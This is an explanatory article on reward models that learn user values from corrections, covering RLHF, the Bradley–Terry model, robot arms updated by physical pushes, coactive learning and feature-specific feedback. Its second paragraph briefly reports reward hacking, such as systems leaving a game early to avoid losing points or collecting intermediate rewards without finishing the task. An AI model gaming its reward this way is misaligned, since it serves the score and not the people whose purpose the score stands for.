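# Reward models that learn what users value through interactive correction

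## What is a reward model, and why learn one from corrections?

A reward model is a learned function that scores what an AI system does, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, as a stand-in for a person's judgement. Developers mostly use it in training, where the system practises until its behaviour earns high scores. Most commonly, people compare pairs of answers, and developers collect these comparisons once and fit the reward model to them. A reward model can also learn interactively, from a user who watches the system, corrects it and then sees whether its next attempt is better.

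The idea of a reward model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The rule that chooses the system's actions is its policy. A sequence of states and actions, such as one complete movement of a robot arm, is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the trajectory's return. Traditionally, an engineer writes the reward function by hand. This works for a board game, where winning is easy to define, but much less well for a household robot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions systems that left a game early to avoid losing points and others that accumulated intermediate rewards without finishing the task. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system obtains a high score in a way that does not serve the score's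 purpose.

People are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at writing down what makes it acceptable, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A learned reward therefore starts from people's judgements of examples, and an algorithm looks for a scoring function that would explain those judgements.

### The standard method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to do this for language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from this model, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes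 answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, because the reward model was trained only on answers from that model.

The method asks for choices because choices are easier to give than scores. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, to borrow the example in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), and still be confident about which of two answers is better. Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, then

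P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. With a reward gap of 1, people choose the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time; with a gap of 2 it is about 88%, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change none of them. The score therefore doesn't measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms. The "chosen" answer in the data may even be wrong, as long as the alternative was worse.

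In a language model the reward function is a large neural network. Robotics researchers often use something simpler, a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features:

R(trajectory) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ.

Each φ is a feature, a measurable property of the behaviour added up along the trajectory, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The four features in this task are the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person, and how upright the cup is. Suppose one movement stays two units farther from the laptop than another, they are otherwise the same, and the weight on that feature is 0.5. The reward gap is then 1, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the user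 picks the more distant path 73% of the time. Learning uses the same model to estimate the weights from the user's picks.

### What a fixed preference dataset leaves out

A fixed preference dataset is a set of judgements that developers collect once and train on without returning to the people who gave them. It doesn't record the reason behind a choice. Someone who picked answer A may have liked its accuracy or its bullet points, and the record looks the same either way. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a choice alone also doesn't show how strong the preference was. Some developers ask about strength but discard the answer. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes early work at Anthropic that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and reduced them to a binary signal before training the reward model.

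People may have reasons for their ratings that nobody thought to ask about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated preferences with their ratings of AI answers. The ratings were most strongly associated with length, which the survey had not covered. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points, while lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more. People may like length for its own sake, or longer answers may simply contain more information. A reward model that learns from such ratings alone cannot separate the two explanations, and it may well end up giving padding high scores.

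Asking for reasons seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three judges compared the behaviour of trained systems without knowing which was which. In one setting, adding reasons to the preference labels raised a system's win rate from 33.1% to 65.4%. Ordinary preference learning with a regularisation term, which discourages overfitting, reached 68.3% in the same setting, so some of the benefit was available without collecting reasons.

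A fixed dataset also becomes outdated, because people compared answers from the early model and reinforcement learning then produces a different model whose answers they never saw. Ackermann and colleagues report that the reward model's scores usually keep rising while the quality that people perceive stalls or falls. They show that even with unlimited comparisons of the early model's answers, training may miss the best policy, because the reward model that fits those answers best is generally not the one that fits the later answers best. They propose reweighting the old comparisons to give more influence to answers the current policy is likely to write. They consider collecting new comparisons too slow and expensive.

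Commercial developers often collect new comparisons in stages, so their datasets are only partly fixed. Lambert reports that data suppliers deliver in weekly batches, that a contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks, and that the developers of Llama 2 went through 14 stages of collection. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) distinguishes offline from online RLHF and notes that developers prefer offline RLHF when annotators can't respond in real time.

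Standard RLHF also pools everyone's choices and treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Even the people who asked for truthfulness wanted different things, such as sourced claims, expert opinion or unpopular views. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, so the full range of views is probably wider.

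Pooling such people's preferences amounts to holding an election. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the reward, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. Suppose 55 people in 100 rank three answers in the order bold, bland, poor, and the other 45 rank them bland, poor, bold. The bold answer beats each rival by 55 to 45, so its score is 55%. The bland answer gets 45% against the bold one and 100% against the poor one, so its score is 72.5%. The reward model therefore ranks the bland answer first, although a majority prefers the bold one.

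### The interactive loop

Learning from corrections replaces the single round of collection with a cycle. For the robot with the coffee cup, one turn of it goes like this:

1. The robot plans the path with the highest reward under its current weights, and begins to move.
2. The user sees the cup heading over the laptop and pushes the arm aside.
3. The learner compares the planned path with the corrected one and changes the weights so that the corrected path scores higher.
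4. The robot plans again with the new weights, and the user watches to see whether the problem has gone.

The cycle can run once, every few weeks, or several times a minute. Some robots update while they are still moving. In a user study by Merker and colleagues, where people answered questions about pairs of movements, the program revised its estimate of the weights after every answer and used it to choose the next question. Kaufmann and colleagues describe RLHF in general as repeating two phases, learning the reward and then training the policy on it, without needing the person to be present the whole time.

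The cycle keeps feedback from going stale, because the user always reacts to what the current policy does. When a system serves one person, it also removes the need to pool feedback from many people, because that person's corrections can set their own weights. The cycle is less helpful for learning why the user made a correction. Someone who drags a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) observe in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. Any of these changes could be the one the user wanted.

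One drawback of learning from corrections is that it needs a person who is watching and able to respond. The policy also has to train against a reward that keeps changing, which Kaufmann and colleagues list among the field's technical difficulties. And since the system's behaviour determines what the user sees and corrects, its mistakes can influence the feedback meant to remove them.

### What each kind of feedback asks of the user

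| Feedback | What the user does | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task, or guides the robot through it | A whole example of behaviour the user considers good |
| Comparison | Looks at two or more options and picks one | An ordering of the options shown |
| Rating | Gives one option a score, or a thumbs up or down | A level of approval on the user's own scale |
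| Correction | Watches the system and changes, or criticises, what it did | A better version, or a description of the fault |

Demonstrations require the most from users, who have to be able to do the task themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine; a driver may not want a self-driving car to copy their own style. Comparisons don't require the user to be able to do the task, but each answer provides little information. In a study by Merker and colleagues, twelve people who answered comparison questions reported a physical demand of 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, while twelve others who guided a robot by hand reported 31.7. The difference in overall workload was much smaller, 17.4 against 24.2, and could be due to chance in groups of this size.

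Users who give ratings must apply the same scale to every item, which is harder than it looks. In the user study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar returns. The rewards learned from their ratings still trained policies almost as good as those from simulated, consistent raters. Lambert reports that common practice in language-model work is to train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary data.

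Corrections fall between demonstrations and comparisons in what they require of the user. The user must notice a fault and know something better, but does not have to produce the whole behaviour, and the effort goes where the system is failing. A learner can treat a correction as a comparison in which the corrected trajectory was preferred to the original. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They write demonstrations and emergency stops in the same form, which lets them measure how far each kind of feedback narrows down the possible weights.

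In a small grid world with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, because every step of a demonstration rules out the alternatives at that point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, followed by corrections. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, whereas a correction must start from the same place as the movement it corrects. These results assume a teacher who never makes a mistake, which favors demonstrations in particular, and they provide little evidence about how well a tired person can guide a heavy robot arm.

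### Updating a reward model and editing a memory

Chatbot users can already correct what their assistants remember, which resembles this loop but works differently. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions and files. OpenAI keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, and may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. The Decoder reports that users can fix an entry with a "Make a correction" button. Anthropic lets Claude users pause memory or erase it permanently.

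A correction can edit a language model's memory of a user instead of a reward model. One common form of memory, which *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examines, is a readable note that condenses thousands of events from the user's history. The language model reads the note before it answers, so editing it changes what the model reads but not the model itself. If a user asks for shorter answers, the note might include the sentence "prefers short answers", and the model has to work out each time what counts as short. A corrected reward model would instead give long answers lower scores. That can change which answer scores highest for prompts the user has never written, but it affects behaviour only once a policy trains on the new scores or a program uses them to select an answer. An edit to the note is also much easier to inspect and undo than a change spread across a neural network.

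Agents can use memory to act and learn from corrections. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) tested AI agents that store what users tell them, and changed the users' preferences partway through. Agents that only asked questions before acting did badly after the change because they relied on outdated memories and saw no need to ask. Agents that also accepted corrections after acting overwrote the old memories and recovered. These memories were written statements about the user, which the language model has to interpret afresh for each task, whereas a reward model would have given a score.

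## What does a correction reveal about what someone values?

Robot arms commonly respond to a push with impedance control. The arm behaves as if a spring held it to its planned path, so it gives way while someone pushes and returns to the plan when they let go. If the arm is carrying a mug too high above the table, the person has to hold it down for the rest of the movement. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that robots should learn from the push instead. People mostly push a robot because it is doing something wrong, which suggests that its reward is wrong, and the direction of the push is evidence about how to change the reward.

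### From a push to new weights

To use this evidence, the robot needs a model of why people push. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the person has weights in mind for the features of the task, and that pushing costs effort. The person's reward is then

w·φ − λ‖push‖²,

where w·φ is the weighted sum of features from the linear reward, ‖push‖² is the squared size of the push, and λ sets how much effort counts. Someone with this reward intervenes when the better path is worth the effort of producing it. People misjudge, so the model only makes rewarding pushes more likely than unrewarding ones.

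A push moves the arm at one point, but the features describe a whole trajectory, so the robot has to estimate which trajectory the person had in mind. It treats its planned path like an elastic band fixed at both ends, so pulling one point aside also moves the neighbouring points. It then uses the bent path as the corrected trajectory. This guess leaves out some things a person might want, such as a slower movement along the same path.

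For any candidate weights, the model says how probable the corrected trajectory is. An exact calculation would compare it with every other trajectory the person could have chosen, which takes too long while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it around the planned path:

P(corrected | original, w) ≈ exp(w·[φ(corrected) − φ(original)] − λ‖corrected − original‖²).

The probability rises with the reward gained and falls with the distance between the two paths, which stands in for effort. Used alone, this formula would push the weights to infinity, because a larger weight on a feature that increased always makes the correction look more probable. The method therefore includes a prior, a bell curve centred on the starting weights w₀, which makes distant weights less plausible. After taking logarithms, the robot looks for the w that maximises

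w·[φ(corrected) − φ(original)] − ‖w − w₀‖² / (2η),

where η is the variance of the bell curve. The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't depend on w. At the maximum the derivative is zero:

φ(corrected) − φ(original) − (w − w₀)/η = 0.

Rearranging gives the update. With several corrections the differences simply add up, so the robot can apply the same rule after each one:

new weights = old weights + η × [φ(corrected) − φ(original)].

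The step size η reflects how much the designer trusts the starting weights. A designer who trusts them chooses a narrow bell curve, so each correction changes them only a little. Effort helps explain why people's pushes are informative, but the update has no separate term for it. A hard push changes the weights more than a gentle one only because it bends the path further.

For example, the robot that carries coffee past a laptop might plan a path with a clearance of 0.2 and a height of 0.5, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. The user's push changes these values to 0.5 and 0.6. With a step size of 1, the weight on clearance rises by 0.3 and the weight on height by 0.1. The update raises the weight on height even if the user meant to change only the clearance, though a variant updates only the weight on the feature that changed most.

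One push may not be enough to change the path the robot chooses. If both weights started at zero, the corrected path now scores 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 more than the original on these two features. Suppose the corrected path is longer, its extra length lowers its reward by 0.25, and the weight on length is fixed. If these were the only two paths, the robot would return to the original after the first push and again after the second. A third identical push would raise the corrected path's gain on the two features to 0.3, and the robot would take that path without help.

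If the learner instead treated the push as a Bradley–Terry comparison, one gradient step of the same size would multiply both changes by the model's current probability that the user prefers the original path. With weights of zero, that probability is one half, so the weights would rise by 0.15 and 0.05. Later steps would shrink as the model assigned a higher probability to the user's choice. The update of Bajcsy and colleagues does not shrink in this way, and it keeps changing the weights until the user stops pushing.

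Changing the weights, and not just the path, lets a correction carry over to the rest of the task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that moves closer to a second table after someone pushes it closer to the first. In the paper's simulation of the laptop task, a learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path in the direction of each push needed more corrections, because each one changed the path only locally.

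The shortcuts in the derivation seem to worsen the robot's behaviour only slightly, at least in a very small problem. The robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possibility. Losey and colleagues compared this with a fuller calculation in a simulated task where one unknown weight was either 0 or 1. When the simulated person followed the assumed model, the normalised shortfall from ideal behaviour was 0.62 with the single estimate and 0.55 with the fuller calculation. It is hard to know whether the gap stays this small on an arm with many joints and features, because nobody can run the fuller calculation there in real time.

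### Do people find it easier?

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed robot arm carried a cup in three tasks. It started each task with a wrong reward, so it tilted the cup in one, carried it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each person did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that used impedance control. Each movement took 15 seconds.

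People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and its movements came closer to the desired ones. All three differences were statistically clear (p < 0.0001). The survey showed large differences as well, with one exception:

| Survey scale (1 to 7, higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
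| Robot worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate its response to corrections | 4.90 | 4.70 |

People did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. This is roughly what the calculation above predicts, because the weights change with every push but the person sees a difference only when a new path scores better than the old one.

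The study is better evidence about communication than about values. The experimenters chose the correct reward themselves, showed participants the desired movement and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible. They also gave the robot the relevant feature in advance, so each task had only one weight to learn. Under these conditions, ten people could communicate a known preference to a robot with a few pushes. The study did not test whether someone at home with several half-formed preferences could do the same.

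The derivation also assumes that each correction is separate evidence, but people often push in sequences, where the second push finishes or repairs the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and lets the robot reason about how several corrections are connected. The robot's features must also be able to represent what the person wants. If the reason for a push is missing from them, the robot will attribute the push to whichever features happened to change. For this reason, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has the robot estimate how well it can explain each push before learning from it.

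### Coactive learning

The same update had already appeared in work on search engines. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) considered systems whose users improve a result without making it perfect. Suppose a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The user would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C. This order is an improvement, but it is unlikely to be the best possible ranking, since there may be better pages the user never saw. In coactive learning, the system learns from a series of such improvements, without receiving a score or needing to be shown the best answer.

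Their basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero. In each round it does the following:

1. It receives a context, such as a search query.
2. It presents the option with the highest score under its current weights.
3. The user returns an option they like better.
4. It adds the features of the returned option to the weights and subtracts the features of the one it presented.

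Step 4 is the update for the pushed robot arm with a step size of 1. Bajcsy and colleagues derived it from a model of why people push, whereas Shivaswamy and Joachims wanted an algorithm that provably improves even when users give weak feedback.

How fast it improves depends on how much better the returned options are. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback α-informative if the user closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the option presented and the best one available. Suppose that the system presents something worth 4 to the user when the best option is worth 10. With α = 0.25, the user has to return something worth at least 5.5. Real users sometimes fall short, and a slack term ξ records by how much. A user who returns an option worth 5 has a slack of 0.5, and one who mistakenly returns an option worth 3 has a slack of 2.5. In symbols, with U for the value to the user,

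U(returned) − U(presented) ≥ α × [U(best) − U(presented)] − ξ.

The algorithm doesn't need to know α or ξ, which serve only to analyse it.

The measure of success is average regret, which is the gap between the best option and the presented one, averaged over all rounds. After T rounds, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

average regret ≤ 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (average slack) / α.

Here w\* is the vector of the user's true weights, ‖w\*‖ is its length, and R is the maximum length of a feature vector. If users always meet the α condition, the slack is zero and the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 makes the bound ten times larger, and offsetting that takes a hundred times as many rounds.

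### Why the regret shrinks

The proof compares two measures of the learned weights, the first of which is their length. In each round, the algorithm updates the weights by adding the difference between the features of the user's alternative and those of the option it presented. This difference is at most 2R long. The algorithm presented the option that scored highest under its current weights, so the user's alternative scores no higher under those weights. The difference is therefore at a right angle to the current weights or points away from them, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of the weights grows by at most 4R² per round. After T rounds, the weights are at most 2R√T long.

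The other measure is how closely the learned weights agree with the user's true weights, w\*, calculated by multiplying the two vectors feature by feature and adding the results. Each correction raises this total by exactly the correction's value to the user. The total cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the combined value of all corrections is at most 2R√T × ‖w\*‖.

If the system kept making equally bad suggestions, users would keep making equally large improvements. The total value of these improvements would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and eventually exceed a limit that grows only with √T. The average improvement per round must therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. Each improvement closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the system's suggestion and the best option, so the average gap must shrink at least that fast too.

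No algorithm can beat this rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims show this with a sequence of contexts that each depend on a different feature, so nothing the system learns in one round helps in the next. Contexts in real tasks usually share features, so learning can be faster. In an experiment on web-search data, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 increased regret by much less than a factor of ten, because simulated users who had to provide only a small improvement often provided a larger one.

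The guarantee assumes that a fixed weighted sum of the given features describes what the user values. It also covers only the options presented, so the learned weights may not match the true ones. If two features always rise and fall together, the system can present excellent options while crediting the wrong feature, and the mistake will show only when the features stop varying together. Recurring errors leave some regret that more rounds won't remove, because the average slack stays in the bound. Regret did level off above zero in the experiments with noisy feedback on search results.

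Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's behaviour provides improvements, using records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google. They moved the results that a student clicked to the top of the list, and used relevance rankings by five human assessors to compare the new list with the old one. The new list was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the remaining cases the clicks had left the order unchanged. The finding held when the students had unknowingly received lists in reverse order or with the top two results swapped. A bad list is easier to improve on, although it may also make good results harder to find.

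### Teaching a robot by improving its plans

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied the preference perceptron to two robots, one for household chores and one for a grocery checkout. The robots learned between attempts rather than mid-movement. A user either watched planned movements in a simulator and picked one that was better than the robot's first choice, or moved a single point on the planned path. To move a point, the user took hold of the checkout robot's arm, whose motors cancelled its weight, or dragged a marker on a screen for the household robot.

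What the robot could learn from a correction depended largely on the choice of features. Jain and colleagues labelled objects with properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, liquid or electronic, and gave each pair of properties its own weights, so a user who moves a glass of water away from a laptop teaches the robot something about carrying any liquid near any electronic device. Another 75 features described the posture of the arm, the tilt and shaking of the object, and its distance from surrounding surfaces.

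The researchers tested the method on 35 household and 16 checkout tasks, using movements that experts had rated from 1 to 5. They compared it with a planner that only avoided collisions, a planner with hand-written preferences, and an algorithm that treated every correction as the ideal movement. The scores below show how close the expert rating of the robot's first choice came to the best available, where 1 is perfect. They are averages over 20 rounds of feedback on tasks new to the robot.

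| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Corrections treated as ideal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Corrections treated as improvements | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last two rows are the most informative because both methods learned from corrections and differed mainly in how they interpreted them. A learner that treats each correction as ideal collects contradictory examples, because a user may replace a movement with a better one today and reject that better one tomorrow.

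In a small user study, five students trained the checkout robot and two trained the household robot, on ten tasks each. Users typically made about three choices between movements and two corrections of a point on the path per task. Training the checkout robot took an average of 5.5 minutes per task. After about five rounds of feedback, users rated the results above those of a system trained on the expert ratings. Two of the checkout users had given that system low scores, possibly because their preferences differed from the expert's. Users corrected points on the path more often when the task was hard, presumably because none of the robot's suggestions was good enough.

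*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) extends the approach to vaguer feedback. Its method turns each piece of feedback into a loss, a number that is high for actions that conflict with the feedback, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. When the feedback is an improved action, one such adjustment is the same as the coactive update. When it is an instruction such as "avoid doors", the loss is high for every action that takes the robot nearer to doors than its own choice would. Here α describes how closely the loss matches what the teacher wants, and nobody can calculate it in practice. The researchers tested the method on a simulated small car in three houses. In the house where the teacher wanted to avoid doors, exact corrections, choices between two actions and rough instructions all brought the car close to the teacher's preferred behaviour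 within 5,000 steps. However, the teachers were computer programs, so they had exactly the kind of reward that the method assumes.

### What the timing of a correction adds

All these methods compare the correction with what it replaced, and ignore what the person watched before stepping in. But if correcting takes effort, letting the robot carry on suggests that its behaviour was acceptable, or at least not bad enough to be worth correcting. In the update for the robot arm, a moment without a push changes nothing, because the original and corrected trajectories are the same.

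*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) infers what people value from both how and when they correct a robot. The method assumes that each point on the corrected path is better than the matching point on the robot's planned path. It also assumes that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse in the person's eyes until they intervene, so each moment before the correction is better than the next. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried a version in which the behaviour first improves and then deteriorates. Each assumption yields pairs of states in which one is better than the other, and a small neural network learns to give the better state a higher value.

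The data came from 120 people who each supervised a robot arm for an hour while it put shapes into holes of the same colour. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that each session had 64 such operations and that participants could intervene at any time. They were told that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for its successes. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), which reports on 60 participants, explains that the robot actually followed preset waypoints. Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections that came early enough to leave a usable stretch of movement before and after each one.

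People's values cannot be observed directly, so the researchers tested the learned values on two prediction tasks. In goal inference, a program had to use a correction to work out where the robot should put the object, choosing among points one centimetre apart. In correction forecasting, it had to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in.

The corrected path was a better guide to the goal than the timing of the correction. Wang and Fitzgerald measured the mismatch between the inferred and the true goal, where zero is perfect. In the runs they used to choose between designs, the mismatch was 0.07 for values learned from the corrected path and 0.16 for values learned from timing. Timing was better for forecasting, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for the corrected path. A combination of the two did well on both tasks, but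 it was not significantly better than the corrected path alone at inferring goals, or than timing alone at forecasting.

Two further checks suggest that the network had learned something real about timing. When the researchers shuffled the order of the values before an intervention, five of the six models made worse forecasts, including the combined one. The combined model also did about as well on people whose corrections it had never seen. But everyone had the same assigned task, so the model may have learned what most people consider a badly placed shape and little about how individuals differ.

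The study also tested a linear reward, the kind used in the simpler updates. When a weighted sum of features replaced the neural network, the mismatch for values learned from the corrected path rose from 0.07 to 1.57. The features described motion towards a goal, such as its direction and smoothness, and a weighted sum might have done better with a different set. Still, the simpler updates, which are easy to derive and quick enough to run during a push, may miss much of what a correction contains.

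Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot. They also made forecasts only for movements that someone did correct, so they predicted when a person would step in but not whether they would. A robot that planned with these values would move in new ways, and people might respond differently. Whether they would need to correct it less is untested.

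## How can the learner tell which features a correction was about?

The push that moved the cup away from the laptop also raised it slightly, so with the basic update the robot also learned to carry the cup higher, whether or not the user wanted that. A user who prefers the cup low then has to push it down, and that push may tilt the cup or bring it back towards the laptop.

### Updating only the feature that changed most

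Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the robot should assume each push is about a single feature. Real users don't give ideal corrections that isolate what they want to change, according to the abstract of their paper, which CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) quotes. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group based at Berkeley.)

Losey and colleagues justify the rule by considering a user who wants to change only one weight. The ideal push would produce the path that the robot would have planned with that weight changed. The robot could compute the ideal push for each weight and find the one most similar to the real push. This takes too long during a movement, so the method assumes that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature. Under that assumption, the best match is the weight whose feature changed most, and the robot updates only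 that weight, by the same amount as in the basic update.

In the laptop example, the weight on clearance rises by 0.3 and the weight on height stays the same. The robot chooses which feature to update at each moment of contact, so the user can still correct the height with another push. The features need comparable scales, because otherwise the robot would nearly always choose a distance in centimetres over a distance in metres.

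Losey and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated user who wanted a cup carried lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. A robot that updated every weight learned to move closer to the user, who then had to undo this. The user corrected that robot during 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updated one weight at a time. When the simulated user pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved the same.

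The results with people were more mixed. Twelve members of the Berkeley community corrected a robot arm that carried a cup, using both the version that updates one weight at a time and the version that updates them all. In one task the robot carried the cup too high. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so two weights needed correcting. When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time brought them closer to the correct values. When only the height weight was wrong, updating one at a time changed the angle weight less but learned the height weight less accurately. A plausible reason is that pushing the cup down also tilted it, and whenever the tilt changed more than the height, the robot didn't update the height weight.

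With the one-feature rule, fewer pushes moved a weight in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. However, they did not push with significantly less force or for significantly less time, and neither rule was clearly better overall in the paths the arm followed. The one-feature rule mainly improved the robot's final weights, which would matter the next time it did the task.

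The rule fails when the side effect of a push is larger than the effect the user wanted. Suppose an arm is easier to lift than to slide sideways, and a push meant to avoid the laptop raises the height by 0.3 and the clearance by only 0.1. The robot then increases the weight on height and learns nothing about the laptop, whereas with the basic update it would have learned a little. The rule also ignores one of the changes when someone wants to change two things with one push. The participants had only two features to correct, both easy to understand, and these errors may be more common when there are dozens.

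### Asking which feature mattered

A system can also ask the user which feature mattered. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this for preference queries. Users saw two ways a simulated car could drive through the same traffic, chose the one they preferred, and then said which feature was most responsible for their preference.

To learn from the second answer, the system needs a model of how people choose a feature. Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the one that contributes most to the difference in reward. If dᵢ is the size of the difference between the two options on feature i, and wᵢ is its weight, then

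P(user names feature i) = exp(β wᵢ dᵢ) / [exp(β w₁ d₁) + … + exp(β wₖ dₖ)].

The rationality coefficient β sets how closely people's answers are assumed to follow their reward. At β = 0 the answers are random, and they become more reliable as β grows.

Suppose one robot path has 0.3 more clearance and 0.1 more height than another, the user prefers more of both, and β is 5. If both weights are 1, the user names clearance with a probability of 73%. If the weight on height is 4 instead, height contributes more to the reward gap and the probability falls to 38%, about half as much. The choice of path would barely help distinguish these cases, because the user would probably pick the same path in both.

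The system also chooses its questions by considering every answer the user might give and picking the question that should, on average, rule out the most candidate weights. In simulations with 20 true rewards and seven driving features, adding the feature question brought the learned weights closer to the true ones for the same number of queries. The advantage remained when the simulated users made mistakes.

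Basu and colleagues also ran a pilot study to estimate how reliable people are. The rationality coefficient for the comparisons was 1.6 when people only compared and 5.65 when they also named a feature. With a reward gap of 1, these coefficients correspond to picking the better option 83% and more than 99% of the time, respectively. Asking for a reason may make people look more carefully. But when the system plans to ask about features, it also tends to choose pairs that differ in only a few ways, which are easier to compare.

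Some questions have no clear answer because several features contribute about equally. In a simulation with one true reward, letting users say "I don't know" raised the probability that the system assigned to nearly correct weights from about 0.6 to 0.8. When the system also accounted for possible "I don't know" answers when choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues had expected a more accurate model of the user to help, and suspect that this model interacts badly with their measure of a good question.

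In the main study, ten students answered 20 queries of each type. They then compared how the learned systems drove in ten new situations, and chose the version learned with feature questions 74% of the time. This evidence is unusually direct because the students judged the results by their own preferences, not by a goal the experimenter gave them. The comparison matched the number of queries but not the effort, because each query with a feature question required two answers. The features also have to make sense to users, which is easy for speed and lane position but not for the internal features of a neural network.

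### What people leave unsaid

When people explain a choice, they usually mention what mattered and leave out the rest. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) uses these omissions as evidence. Users say which option they prefer overall and on each feature (for example, which mushroom has the better colour), then describe the features that mattered. The method infers that any feature they did not mention was irrelevant to the choice.

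For example, a user might prefer a tall green mushroom to a short red one and explain that they like the colour. If height was irrelevant, they should also prefer a short green mushroom to a tall red one. The method adds this comparison to the training data without asking, and does the same for every way of swapping the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms. If the mushrooms differ on six features and the user mentions only colour, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the other five, so one answer becomes 32 comparisons. In these comparisons, the preferred mushroom is tall exactly as often as the rejected one, so height doesn't help the learner predict which mushroom the user prefers.

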